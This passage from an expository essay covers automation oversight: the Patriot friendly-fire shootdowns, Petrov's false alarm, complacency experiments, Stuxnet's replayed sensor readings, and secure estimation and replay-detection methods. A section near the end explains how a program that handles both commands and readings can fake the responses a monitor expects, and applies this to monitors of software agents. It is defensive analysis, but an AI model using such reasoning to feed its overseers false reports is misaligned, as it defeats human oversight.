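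This does not excuse every mistake. The temperature limits for the drain pipe were in written procedures, and the falling pressure should have made the operators more doubtful about the pressurizer level. Still, the design and training seem to explain more than the failings of four individuals do, because they would have pushed the next crew toward the same mistake. Maintenance is also partly to blame, though people tend to overlook it when they choose between blaming the operators and blaming the design. Water had leaked into the feedwater system's air lines at least twice before, and the plant had kept running with a leaking valve, which made the valve's temperature warning easy to dismiss.

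At about 6:00, Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's manufacturer at the site, joined a conference call about the accident. Rogers testified that he asked whether the block valve was closed, and that Kunder, who did not know, sent someone to find out. Witnesses disagree about whether his question led the crew to close it. Frederick credited a supervisor from the next shift, but also said that the crew closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to try.

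## Patriot missile batteries in 2003 and the human veto

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air-defense batteries twice fired at what their radar screens showed as an enemy missile and destroyed a friendly aircraft, killing three airmen in total. The soldiers operating the system had about a minute, or less, to question what the screen showed. The crew at Three Mile Island had more than two hours to question what an indicator lamp showed.

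A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station. Its software sorts radar echoes into aircraft, ballistic missiles and other classes, and shows each as a symbol. In manual mode, the battery fires only if an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator vetoes the launch in time. Crews can choose the mode separately for each kind of threat and can still abort a missile in flight, as Paul Scharre explains in *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons.

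Holding fire is not a safe state for a Patriot battery, because the incoming missile may be real. In 2003, nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriots were defending. The batteries engaged all nine, and none did any damage, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense.

### The British Tornado

In the early hours of March 23, local time, the second of a pair of Royal Air Force Tornados was returning to its base in Kuwait. As the aircraft began its descent, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at the battery and fired in self-defense. The Ministry of Defence published the British inquiry's findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

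The crew checked the track using identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system that sends a coded challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. They received no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, which may not have triggered a cockpit warning. The encrypted part of the system had passed a check on the ground, but there was no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment.

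A reply to the crew's challenge would have ruled out a missile, but silence was much weaker evidence, because a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder wouldn't reply either. The software had already counted the missing reply when it classified the track, so the challenge added little new evidence.

The Defense Science Board compared some 41,000 coalition sorties with nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1, and found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Suppose that one friendly aircraft in 20 fails to reply. Silence is then 20 times as likely from a missile as from a friend, which cuts odds of 4,000 to 1 in favor of a friend to 200 to 1. Sorties are only a rough guide to what one battery sees. To reverse those odds, the flight path would have to be more than 200 times as typical of a missile as of an aircraft, yet a missile diving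 at a radar looks a lot like an aircraft coming in to land. The inquiry found that the software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were much too broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have.

The crew could not easily get an independent check because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, leaving them only a radio link relayed through a neighboring battery. The lieutenant in charge, a 22-year-old fresh out of training, asked whether other Patriot units could see the missile, according to *Army of None*. None could, but their radars may not have been in a position to see it. If they had an even chance of seeing a real missile, their answer should have halved the odds that there was one. A data link would have helped more. The other Tornado's IFF was working, as The Cove, an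 Australian Army website, points out, and a crew that could see both aircraft would have been more likely to recognize the one it had taken for a missile.

Accounts of how long the crew had differ widely. The Ministry of Defence says they had about one minute to decide, and FlightGlobal reports that they had less than a minute and up to 50 tracks to monitor. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at under ten seconds. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of the human factors in the shootdowns. The Cove reports three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction. These figures may cover different intervals, but about a minute for the decision itself seems best supported.

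Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the inquiry found that the software would likely have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognizing false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence. That seems right, because the crew had followed its rules and training, and the British inquiry listed both among the causes.

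### The hold that fired when somebody lifted it

After the Tornado shootdown, the Army required batteries to use manual mode against anti-radiation missiles and to keep their launchers on standby, so that they could track targets but not fire. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any launch.

The hold worked differently depending on the threat. Before a battery could fire at an anti-radiation missile, somebody had to bring the launchers out of standby and then approve the shot. The batteries stayed in automatic mode against ballistic missiles because there is so little time to react, which left bringing the launchers out of standby as the only human step. Once somebody did that, the battery would fire at any ballistic missile it was already tracking.

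On April 2, a battery near Karbala in central Iraq showed a ballistic missile heading for its own position. At the battalion's command center, the officer directing the air battle ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare for a launch, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Two missiles launched automatically and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

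A factory machine normally needs a separate start command after an emergency stop, but the Patriot's hold had no such command against ballistic missiles. A commander could have taken a second look only while the launchers were still on standby, and the word "ready" did not make that clear.

### Where the accounts differ

US Central Command released a summary of its investigation in December 2004. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that the command center ordered the launch of two missiles, which would mean the shootdown resulted from an ordinary mistaken order to fire. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary as describing an order to bring the battery to "launch status", and adds that somebody violated proper procedures for doing so. Riggs (2004), a television reporter who had traveled with the battalion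 and relied partly on unnamed sources, gives a third version in *Blue On Blue*.

| Account | The order | What the radar had detected |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley, in 2017 | Bring launchers to ready | Nothing; interference created a false track |
| *Army of None* | Bring launchers from standby to operate | Nothing; interference probably created a false track |
| Riggs | Bring launchers up to operate | The F/A-18, shown as a missile |
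| NBC News, on the official summary | Bring the battery to launch status | The F/A-18, mistaken for a missile |
| Washington Post, on the same summary | Launch two missiles | The F/A-18, mistaken for a missile |

Four of the five accounts describe the order as a change in the launchers' status, and the *Post* probably condensed the summary's wording. The sequence Hawley describes is therefore fairly well established, although the evidence for what the officer intended comes mainly from Hawley.

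What the radar detected is less certain. In 2007 Hawley wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18. In 2017 he wrote that it had produced a false ballistic missile track and that the aircraft was in the wrong place. In the later account, the Patriot missiles arrived where the ballistic missile should have been, turned on their own seekers and found White's aircraft nearby. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, according to Riggs, so nobody may ever settle the question.

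The remedy depends on which error occurred. If the software misclassified White's aircraft, better identification might have saved him. If the track was false, even a perfect transponder would not have helped, because nothing was there to answer a challenge. According to *Army of None*, White's IFF was working and the radar showed his aircraft separately, as an aircraft.

The operators thought they had confirmation because a second battery and the command center also showed a missile, which made everyone "increasingly confident", in the official summary's words. But the batteries stood in a line along the road to Baghdad instead of in their usual spread, and their overlapping radars may have interfered with one another. If so, the same interference could have produced both tracks, and the second battery's report was not an independent check.

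The operators could have made a better check with a few keystrokes by calling up the track's flight data, which would have shown whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. According to Riggs, the launchers fired before anyone did this.

An Army board later recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order because it believed there had been enough evidence to abort the missiles in flight. White's father said that the missiles had hit less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch. In that time, the officer would have had to realize that an order to get ready had launched two missiles, work out that the target was false, and abort both missiles. Hawley convincingly attributes the board's view to hindsight bias. Central Command took no disciplinary action.

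The Air Force then imposed a much stricter hold, which barred the Patriots from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. That prevented another accident of the same kind, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get approval. Hawley judges that the decision took the Patriots out of the fight, and considers it lucky that no more missiles came.

### Crews that held their fire, and Stanislav Petrov

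Some crews overrode the system. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen changed the symbol for White's wingman from "unknown" to a ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the wingman survived. The next day, the screen at the battery that had shot White down showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command center and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held fire. Both stories come from Riggs's unnamed sources. If they are accurate, the first crew had more time, and the second had just learned how badly the screen could mislead them.

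The best-known human veto came 20 years earlier. Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. *Army of None* recounts that the Soviet Union was already on alert because its forces had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board three weeks earlier. The system then reported four more missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he told them it was a false alarm.

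Petrov explained his reasons in interviews years later. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He knew that the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radars had detected no missiles, although any missiles might at first have been below the radar horizon. He still put the odds of a real attack at roughly even. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

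Petrov's strongest evidence was the number of missiles, which was too small for an attack, much as 15 at once was too many to be credible in Iraq. The lieutenant who fired at the Tornado had also asked whether other radars could see the missile and got the same answer as Petrov, but the number gave her no reason for doubt, because a single missile diving at her radar was exactly what a real attack would look like.

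Petrov's judgment was good, but his success is weak evidence of how reliable such judgments are. An officer who dismissed every warning would also have been right that night, and would have been useless in a real attack. Nobody knows what Petrov would have reported if the missiles had been real. Even without that problem, one success in one attempt is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a method that works only 5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that a method works at least 95% of the time would take 59 successes in a row.

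### Experiments on people who monitor automation

Laboratory experiments can provide repeated trials, which history does not. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) is the classic study of automation complacency, or poorer monitoring by people who supervise a system that is usually right. Forty volunteers in two experiments used a computer flight simulation for four half-hour sessions.

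In the first experiment, participants kept a marker on a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. They had to catch any malfunctions the system missed. For some participants, the system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or about 56%. For the others, it alternated between those levels every ten minutes. Participants in the constant group caught about 33% of the malfunctions the system missed, compared with about 82% in the alternating group. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes.

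In the second experiment, participants only had to monitor the gauges, and they caught nearly all the failures whether or not the system's reliability varied. So people could spot the failures, but they largely stopped looking when they had other tasks to do and the system behaved consistently.

Those failures were far more common than a Patriot crew would expect. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested a more realistic case, a single failure in a half-hour session, and found that people were less likely to notice it in the last ten minutes than in the first ten.

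Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone watching several instruments should check the reliable ones less often, and will sometimes miss a failure even with the best possible strategy. To show complacency, an experiment has to measure whether people check less often than they should.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults, and recorded how much information each person looked at before accepting its advice. Participants generally checked too little to verify the diagnosis, and those who followed a false one had tended to check least. This answers much of the objection, although the sample was small.

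The mistake of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was closer to following false advice than to missing an event the system failed to report. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested for both errors in 80 students on a simulated flight task. When an automated aid failed to point out an event, participants responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people who had no aid. Many also followed the aid's false instructions even though other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted the aid. Psychologists call this automation bias. It may be worse in a battery than in the laboratory, because the Patriot crew had no reliable instrument that contradicted the symbol.

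### How far training helps

These results depend on conditions that an organization can change. In 1993, people monitored better when the system's reliability varied and when they had no other tasks. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that monitoring also improved after people did the automated task by hand for ten minutes. In the process-plant experiment, participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. But Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded in a review that experts are susceptible too, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Experience of actual failures probably helps, while telling people to be careful probably does little.

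Patriot crews had little of that experience before the war, though the Army could have given them more. Earlier tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, according to Hawley, but the training never covered this. A battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody warned the units in Kuwait, according to an internal Army report that Riggs cites. When false tracks appeared in Kuwait, the manufacturer's trainer could not reproduce them for practice.

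The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley agrees that crews need more expertise but doubts that people can reliably supervise such a system at all, because they cannot stay alert through long stretches when nothing happens. He warns that, with a poorly trained crew, an automated system is in effect fully automatic. The Army later taught trainees to question the system's classifications and included incidents like those of 2003 in their training. Yet in a 2006 test of upgraded software, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still all too frequent. Hawley thought the test crews' training had been inadequate. Better training might therefore still work, but the test shows that the Army found it hard to provide.

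Training also cannot replace a missing independent check. After the Tornado was shot down, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft answer an IFF challenge after takeoff and that the cockpit warning cover every kind of failure. Those measures would have caught the Tornado's fault, but they do not reveal a fault in the equipment of whoever is firing. On December 22, 2024, the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 that its crew mistook for a cruise missile, and narrowly missed another. The ship's identification systems had been failing about 11 times a day, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, and a radar plane overhead that might have corrected the mistake was having problems too.

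TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on duty did not know the IFF was down and that they ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Both men in the first aircraft ejected and survived. The Navy's investigators blamed the captain's decision to fire but also found that other ships had the same fault in their identification software. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting such defects.

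## Stuxnet and the problem of sensors in an attacker's hands

The faults that misled the Patriot crews and the sailors on the *Gettysburg* were accidental, but attackers deliberately falsified the readings at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. A computer worm now called Stuxnet damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, while the control room screens showed normal operation. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) reports, citing unnamed officials, that the United States and Israel developed the worm.

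Ralph Langner, a control-system security consultant, writes in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that an early version of Stuxnet showed operators a recording of normal readings, and that a later version left old normal values on display. A press report that Schneier (2011) quotes in *More Stuxnet News* compared the recording to a bank heist film in which robbers play an old security tape to the guards.

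### The evidence outside the control room

Operators could not have detected the sabotage by watching the screens more carefully, because the screens showed genuine readings from an earlier time, which looked the same whether the centrifuges were running well or breaking. The ratio in the odds formula for weighing a report was therefore 1, meaning the readings gave no evidence either way. A computer that compared the readings with old logs might have caught an exact repeat, but a person would be unlikely to notice one by eye, and logs kept on the same system would have been just as vulnerable to tampering.

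The operators at Three Mile Island were better off because their panel also showed a hot drain pipe and falling pressure, which contradicted the lamp. At Natanz, any other reading that passed through the compromised computers could have been false too.

The broken machines were the best evidence of trouble. Iran's centrifuges were already unreliable. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) cites officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, who put the normal failure rate at up to 10% a year. With 8,692 centrifuges installed at the peak, that would be at most about 430 failures in six months. Warrick reports in *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* that diplomats with access to the IAEA's files counted 900 to 1,000 machines leaving the plant over a few months.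 That was at least twice the normal maximum, a strong sign of trouble, but it didn't show the cause.

The Iranians looked for the cause in the wrong places. For the first couple of years they knew only that centrifuges were failing, according to an interview with Sanger (2012) quoted in *Obama's 'Secret Wars' Against America's Threats*. The attackers expected them to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. When a few machines failed, the Iranians shut down whole groups of 164 to search for sabotage, and fired people. False readings can therefore do harm beyond hiding the damage, because operators come to suspect whatever the readings do not cover, including the staff.

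Cameras that were not part of the plant's control system recorded the losses. The IAEA had installed them at the doors to catch Iran diverting nuclear equipment, and they filmed workers carrying out crate after crate of broken centrifuges. Inspectors examined the machines but could not tell why they had failed. Iranian officials told them the centrifuges had stood idle for months and needed refurbishing.

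Langner thinks that experienced staff in the hall could also have heard the machines change speed during the later attack if they had taken off their protective headsets. Hagerott (2014), a former chief engineer in the US Navy, argues in *Stuxnet and the vital role of critical infrastructure operators and engineers* that operators should watch for physical signals that do not come through electronics. He also blames the Iranian staff for a lack of vigilance. This criticism is partly fair, since they could have listened, but nobody had given them a reason to distrust the screens.

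Eventually the Iranians did distrust their instruments. According to Sanger, word went around the IAEA that they had posted people in the plant to report by radio what they saw. This account is secondhand, but it describes a check that didn't depend on the plant's computers. The check was limited, because someone in the hall could hear a centrifuge break but couldn't see the gas pressure inside it.

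How much damage the worm did remains uncertain. Albright and colleagues inferred that it caused the centrifuge losses because the timing fit and details of the worm matched Iran's centrifuges, but they could not rule out badly made parts as the cause. Officials cited by Sanger said that an attack in the summer of 2010 disabled nearly 1,000 centrifuges, whereas inspection data show a loss of that size in late 2009 or early 2010. The earlier date is better supported because it rests on counts that inspectors made at the time.

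### How many corrupted sensors an operator can outvote

An operator who cannot trust every sensor can install more of them, and control theory gives an exact limit on how far this helps. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, describe the readings with a short equation, in which the attack is written here as a:

y = Cx + a

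The state x is a list of the quantities that matter, such as temperatures and pressures. The matrix C converts the state into the readings the sensors would give without an attack, and y is the list of readings the operator receives. The attack a has one entry per sensor, which can be any number if the attacker controls that sensor and is zero otherwise. The operator knows C and y but not which sensors the attacker controls, and assumes there are at most q of them.

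The operator can always recover the state x if any two different states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. Equivalently, the sensors left after removing any 2q must still determine the state. If two states differ on only 2q sensors, the attacker can make half of those sensors match the false state and leave the other half matching the true one. Either state then explains all the readings with q corrupted sensors, so the operator cannot tell which is true. If the states differ on more than 2q sensors, no set of readings can fit both with q or fewer corrupted sensors.

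Therefore, fewer than half of the sensors must be corrupted at any time. In the simplest case, a group of identical thermometers measures the water in one tank. The water is at 80°C, the attacker wants it to look like 20°C, and the thermometers have no other errors.

| Thermometers | Corrupted | Readings in °C | What a majority vote gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 20, 80, 80 | 80, correct |
| 3 | 2 | 20, 20, 80 | 20, wrong |
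| 4 | 1 | 20, 80, 80, 80 | 80, correct |
| 4 | 2 | 20, 20, 80, 80 | A tie |
| 5 | 2 | 20, 20, 80, 80, 80 | 80, correct |

The fourth thermometer lets the operator detect a second false reading, though not correct it. Two corrupted thermometers would be a majority of three, but among four they only produce a tie, which shows that something is wrong. If stopping is safe, the tie is enough reason to stop.

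Most plants have different kinds of sensors, so the operator cannot count identical readings. The equivalent of a majority vote is to find the plant state that would require the fewest corrupted sensors to explain the readings. This is slow, because 30 sensors allow more than a billion combinations of corrupted and uncorrupted ones. Fawzi and colleagues also analyze a faster method, which minimizes the total size of the discrepancies instead of their number. For identical thermometers, it gives the median reading. In general, it needs stricter conditions than the slower method to guarantee the right answer.

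The condition counts every sensor that would eventually show a difference, so a pressure gauge that responds to a hot tank only after a minute still helps. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems of this mathematical type reach the best possible limit, just under half. But in practice, a sensor may respond so weakly that noise hides the difference. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, found that an error of a fraction of a percent in the model of a mobile phone network could change the calculated number of tolerable corrupted channels by a factor of three. A designer should therefore check how strongly the remaining sensors respond as well as how many there are.

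The limit also assumes that an attacker has to corrupt sensors one by one. An attack on the link between a sensor and the control room counts as an attack on the sensor, so if every reading passes through one compromised computer, a hundred thermometers give no more protection than one. Encrypting the link protects readings in transit, but it doesn't stop someone from heating the thermometer itself.

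### Deciding what to do without knowing the state

Recent research covers what an operator can still do with too few sensors. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) summarizes a result for an attacker who controls s sensors. If the remaining sensors can always determine the system's state after any 2s are removed, only the true state fits the readings. If they can always do so after any s are removed, but not always after 2s are, a finite list of possible states remains. For example, if one of two thermometers is corrupted, readings of 20 and 80 leave two possible temperatures.

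Choosing the state on which the most groups of sensors agree would shorten such a list, but agreement is good evidence only if the attacker could not have arranged it. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) works out when this method fails because false answers also agree with one another.

A safer policy is to stop if any state on the list is dangerous. Al-Eryani analyzes this policy for phone networks in which a learned program adjusts the settings and a monitor can hand control to a simpler, verified program. Many of the readings come from phones, which an attacker can easily obtain. A monitor that considers the whole list never misses a dangerous state, but an attacker who can push the network close to its limits can trigger the handover at will. That is tolerable if the simpler program works well, but it would be much less tolerable at a chemical plant where an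 abrupt stop is itself dangerous.

The monitor also doesn't need full information about the network, because it only has to determine which side of the safety boundary the network is on. In Al-Eryani's example, a monitor that had to reconstruct the full state could tolerate one corrupted channel, one that detected outages in individual cells could tolerate two, and one that measured only the total load could tolerate three.

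Trusted sensors made a larger difference. Adding three counters that the attacker could not influence raised the number of compromised channels the system could tolerate from two to six, which was all the untrusted channels in the example. The three counters could determine the state alone, so the other readings no longer mattered for safety. A single tamper-proof thermometer does the same for the tank, and researchers have applied similar reasoning to using extra sensors to check a learned AI model. Security money is probably better spent protecting a few well-chosen sensors than adding many that share the same weakness.

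Trusted sensors can also help find the corrupted ones. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) uses secure readings and a prediction to work out which states the system could be in, then identifies the suspect sensors whose readings do not fit. This could tell an operator which sensors to repair, while an alarm alone would only show that something is wrong.

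Other results remove some of the original assumptions. *Secure estimator design for Lur'e-type systems with nonuniformly and synchronously sampled measurements* (2026) covers a class of nonlinear systems with irregularly timed readings and proves a bound on the estimation error that does not depend on the size of the attack. *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) lets a computer detect an attack without decrypting the readings. Both still need enough redundant sensors, so the earlier limit still applies.

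Small errors can matter even when the operator's estimate of the system's state looks good. A safety filter, software that blocks dangerous commands, relies on such an estimate, and a false one can make a dangerous command look harmless. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) notes that an attack can disable the filter in this way without setting off an alarm. The paper offers a way to check in advance whether the margin for ordinary errors also covers an attack.

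### A secret test signal

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a test to detect replay attacks on control systems, in which an attacker plays back genuine old sensor readings while doing damage. The supervisor adds small random changes to the commands and checks that the readings change in response, much as somebody who suspects that a video call is a recording can ask the caller to hold up three fingers. The test needs no extra sensors.

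The test starts from the residual, the difference between a reading and its prediction:

residual = actual reading − predicted reading

The prediction comes from earlier readings, the commands and a model of the physics. Some residual is normal because sensors are noisy and the process fluctuates. The chi-squared test squares each residual, divides it by its normal variance and adds up the results over recent readings. For one healthy sensor, each term averages 1, so ten readings give a total of about 10. If the alarm threshold is 18.3, noise alone will push that total over it 5% of the time.

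Without a secret signal, a replay can pass this test. The old readings contain ordinary noise, and the computer also bases its predictions on them, so it ends up predicting the recording. Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, explain that in some systems the chance of an alarm during a replay settles at the false-alarm rate. With the threshold above, the test in those systems raises no alarm 95% of the time whether the readings are live or replayed, so the lack of an alarm is no evidence that they are live. In other systems the predictions drift away from the recording, and the ordinary test catches the replay.

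The secret signal breaks the match. The predictions now include the response to the latest random changes, but the recording contains the response to old ones. In a simple system with one sensor, where each change affects only the next reading, the average term in the test during a replay becomes:

1 + 2s²

Here s is the signal's typical effect on a reading, divided by the normal spread of the residual. The formula has a factor of 2 because the new response is missing and the old one is present, and each adds s². The figures below apply the formula to ten readings with the same threshold of 18.3.

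| Effect of the signal, s | Average total during a replay | Chance of an alarm | Added control cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5% | None |
| 0.5 | 15 | 27% | 1 unit |
| 1 | 30 | 81% | 4 units |

The control cost penalizes straying from the target and using the controls heavily. Mo and Sinopoli proved that the added cost is proportional to the signal's variance, so doubling the size of the random changes quadruples the added cost. A supervisor who waits for more readings can use a weaker signal, but the machine may be breaking in the meantime. When s is 0.5 and the threshold is reset to keep false alarms at 5%, the chance of an alarm rises from 27% over ten readings to about 89% over a hundred.

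In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues tested the method on a model of four connected water tanks with two pumps and two level sensors, averaging the results of 1,000 trials. In one comparison, again with a false-alarm rate of 5%, they accepted a 30% higher control cost to expose a replay that the ordinary test could not reliably detect. That is a large increase to accept all the time. Designers can reduce it by choosing which combination of commands to vary, and Liu and colleagues describe schemes that send the signal only periodically.

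Probing can also help identify the corrupted sensors. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes software that continually estimates which sensors are under attack. It chooses a command that would make intact and corrupted combinations of sensors give clearly different estimates of the machine's state, then disables the sensors it judges compromised. For a drone with a false GPS signal, this is more useful than an alarm, because the drone has to keep flying after the attack is detected.

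### When one system handles both commands and readings

A secret signal works mainly on the assumptions that the supervisor knows the physics well enough to predict the response and that whoever falsifies the readings doesn't know the signal. The first condition is difficult to meet in practice because measuring a plant's behavior precisely can be expensive. Liu and colleagues describe an algorithm that learns the necessary parameters while it sends the test signal.

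Secrecy is harder to guarantee. In *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, Satchidanandan and Kumar require the device that carries out the commands to add a random signal hidden from the sensor. That device must be uncompromised and separate from the sensor.

Suppose that one program receives the supervisor's commands, runs the heater and reports the temperature. The program receives the random changes as part of the commands, so the secrecy assumption fails. It can calculate the response the supervisor expects, add plausible noise and report the result, even if the heater's output never changes. Perfect knowledge of the physics no longer helps the supervisor, because the program can use the same model. More thermometers do not help either if the program reports all of their readings.

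Al-Eryani reaches the same conclusion for monitors that read only messages from the software agents they supervise. Such a monitor cannot tolerate even one corrupted channel, however accurately it detects non-malicious faults. It would need its own command channel to use a secret signal.

Secrecy also does not stop every attack. Weerakkody and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the physics may be able to leave the response to the signal intact and add false data that barely affects the residual. They propose attaching extra components whose behavior changes in a secret sequence, so that the attacker cannot work out a consistent set of false readings. In their simulation, an attacker who knew the sequence stayed hidden, while one who had to guess it was easy to detect. This defense again works only if whoever writes the readings does not know the sequence.

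In the warehouse with the driverless truck, the remote operator could ask a colleague to put a box in aisle 7 at random times, without notifying the truck's software. If the truck reports the box every time, its pictures are probably not a recording. The truck could still fail to report a worker lying behind the box.

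## The Cruise robotaxi that stopped and then moved again

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had just thrown into its path. The taxi stopped with her underneath it, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Unlike the operators at Natanz, Cruise faced no attacker, and the engineers who later examined the car found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

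Those engineers worked for Exponent, a consulting firm that Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) filed their partly redacted analysis with California's utilities commission, along with an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into how Cruise had dealt with regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the timelines in the two documents and is more critical of the car's design than either.

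### From the crosswalk to the final stop

The robotaxi was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, next to a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, the woman began to cross the far side of the intersection against the pedestrian signal. The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk; the robotaxi is moving at about 5.5 mph |
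| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane for the Nissan's; the robotaxi has reached about 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She pauses in front of the Nissan |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
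| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with her underneath, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

The robotaxi correctly tracked both the Nissan and the pedestrian until the Nissan hit her, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But its software checked only whether either would enter the robotaxi's path, not whether the Nissan might knock her into that path.

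Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her by braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed in its lane. It began braking about half a second later. A human driver who reacted only when she landed would have hit her too, because people need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect. Exponent also concluded that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That is hard to reconcile with its calculation, since the Nissan struck her more than two seconds before the robotaxi had to brake to avoid her.

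Koopman also objects that the robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. He thinks this may have broken a California law that requires drivers to slow down for pedestrians in crosswalks or take other action to keep them safe. The second option makes the violation arguable, but a slower car would have had more time to stop.

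### The minimal risk condition

The stop at 1.78 seconds lasted about a twentieth of a second. The car moved again because its software was trying to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that an automated vehicle should reach after a failure. This is the driverless car's version of a safe state, and California's rules call it "a low-risk operating condition" to which the vehicle resorts automatically. Koopman points out that the remaining risk need not be minimal, because the standard that defines the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

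Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a lane, where the car may be hit or may block an ambulance. San Francisco had already clashed with Cruise over robotaxis that obstructed traffic and emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the software's design. The software made an immediate emergency stop only after crashes it classified as more severe. After less severe crashes, it moved the car to the outermost lane and could travel up to 100 feet or a full block to find a place to stop.

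If the robotaxi had stayed put on October 2, another vehicle might have hit it, but moving was almost certain to injure the woman further. Staying stopped was the safest option available to the car, but it moved before anyone could have checked what was underneath.

The car stopped dragging her because its wheel speeds no longer matched, not because it recognized her. Her body was interfering with the wheels, and the software registered the mismatch as a degraded state, meaning that the car's ability to drive was impaired. That triggered a stop, which took another three seconds. Without the mismatch, the car might have dragged her the full 100 feet.

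### Errors about the woman, the impact and the lane

The robotaxi's tracking of the woman became intermittent within a second of the Nissan's impact. It last recognized her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before hitting her. By then the lidars (laser scanners that measure distance) could detect only one raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane, so the software recorded the wrong position for her.

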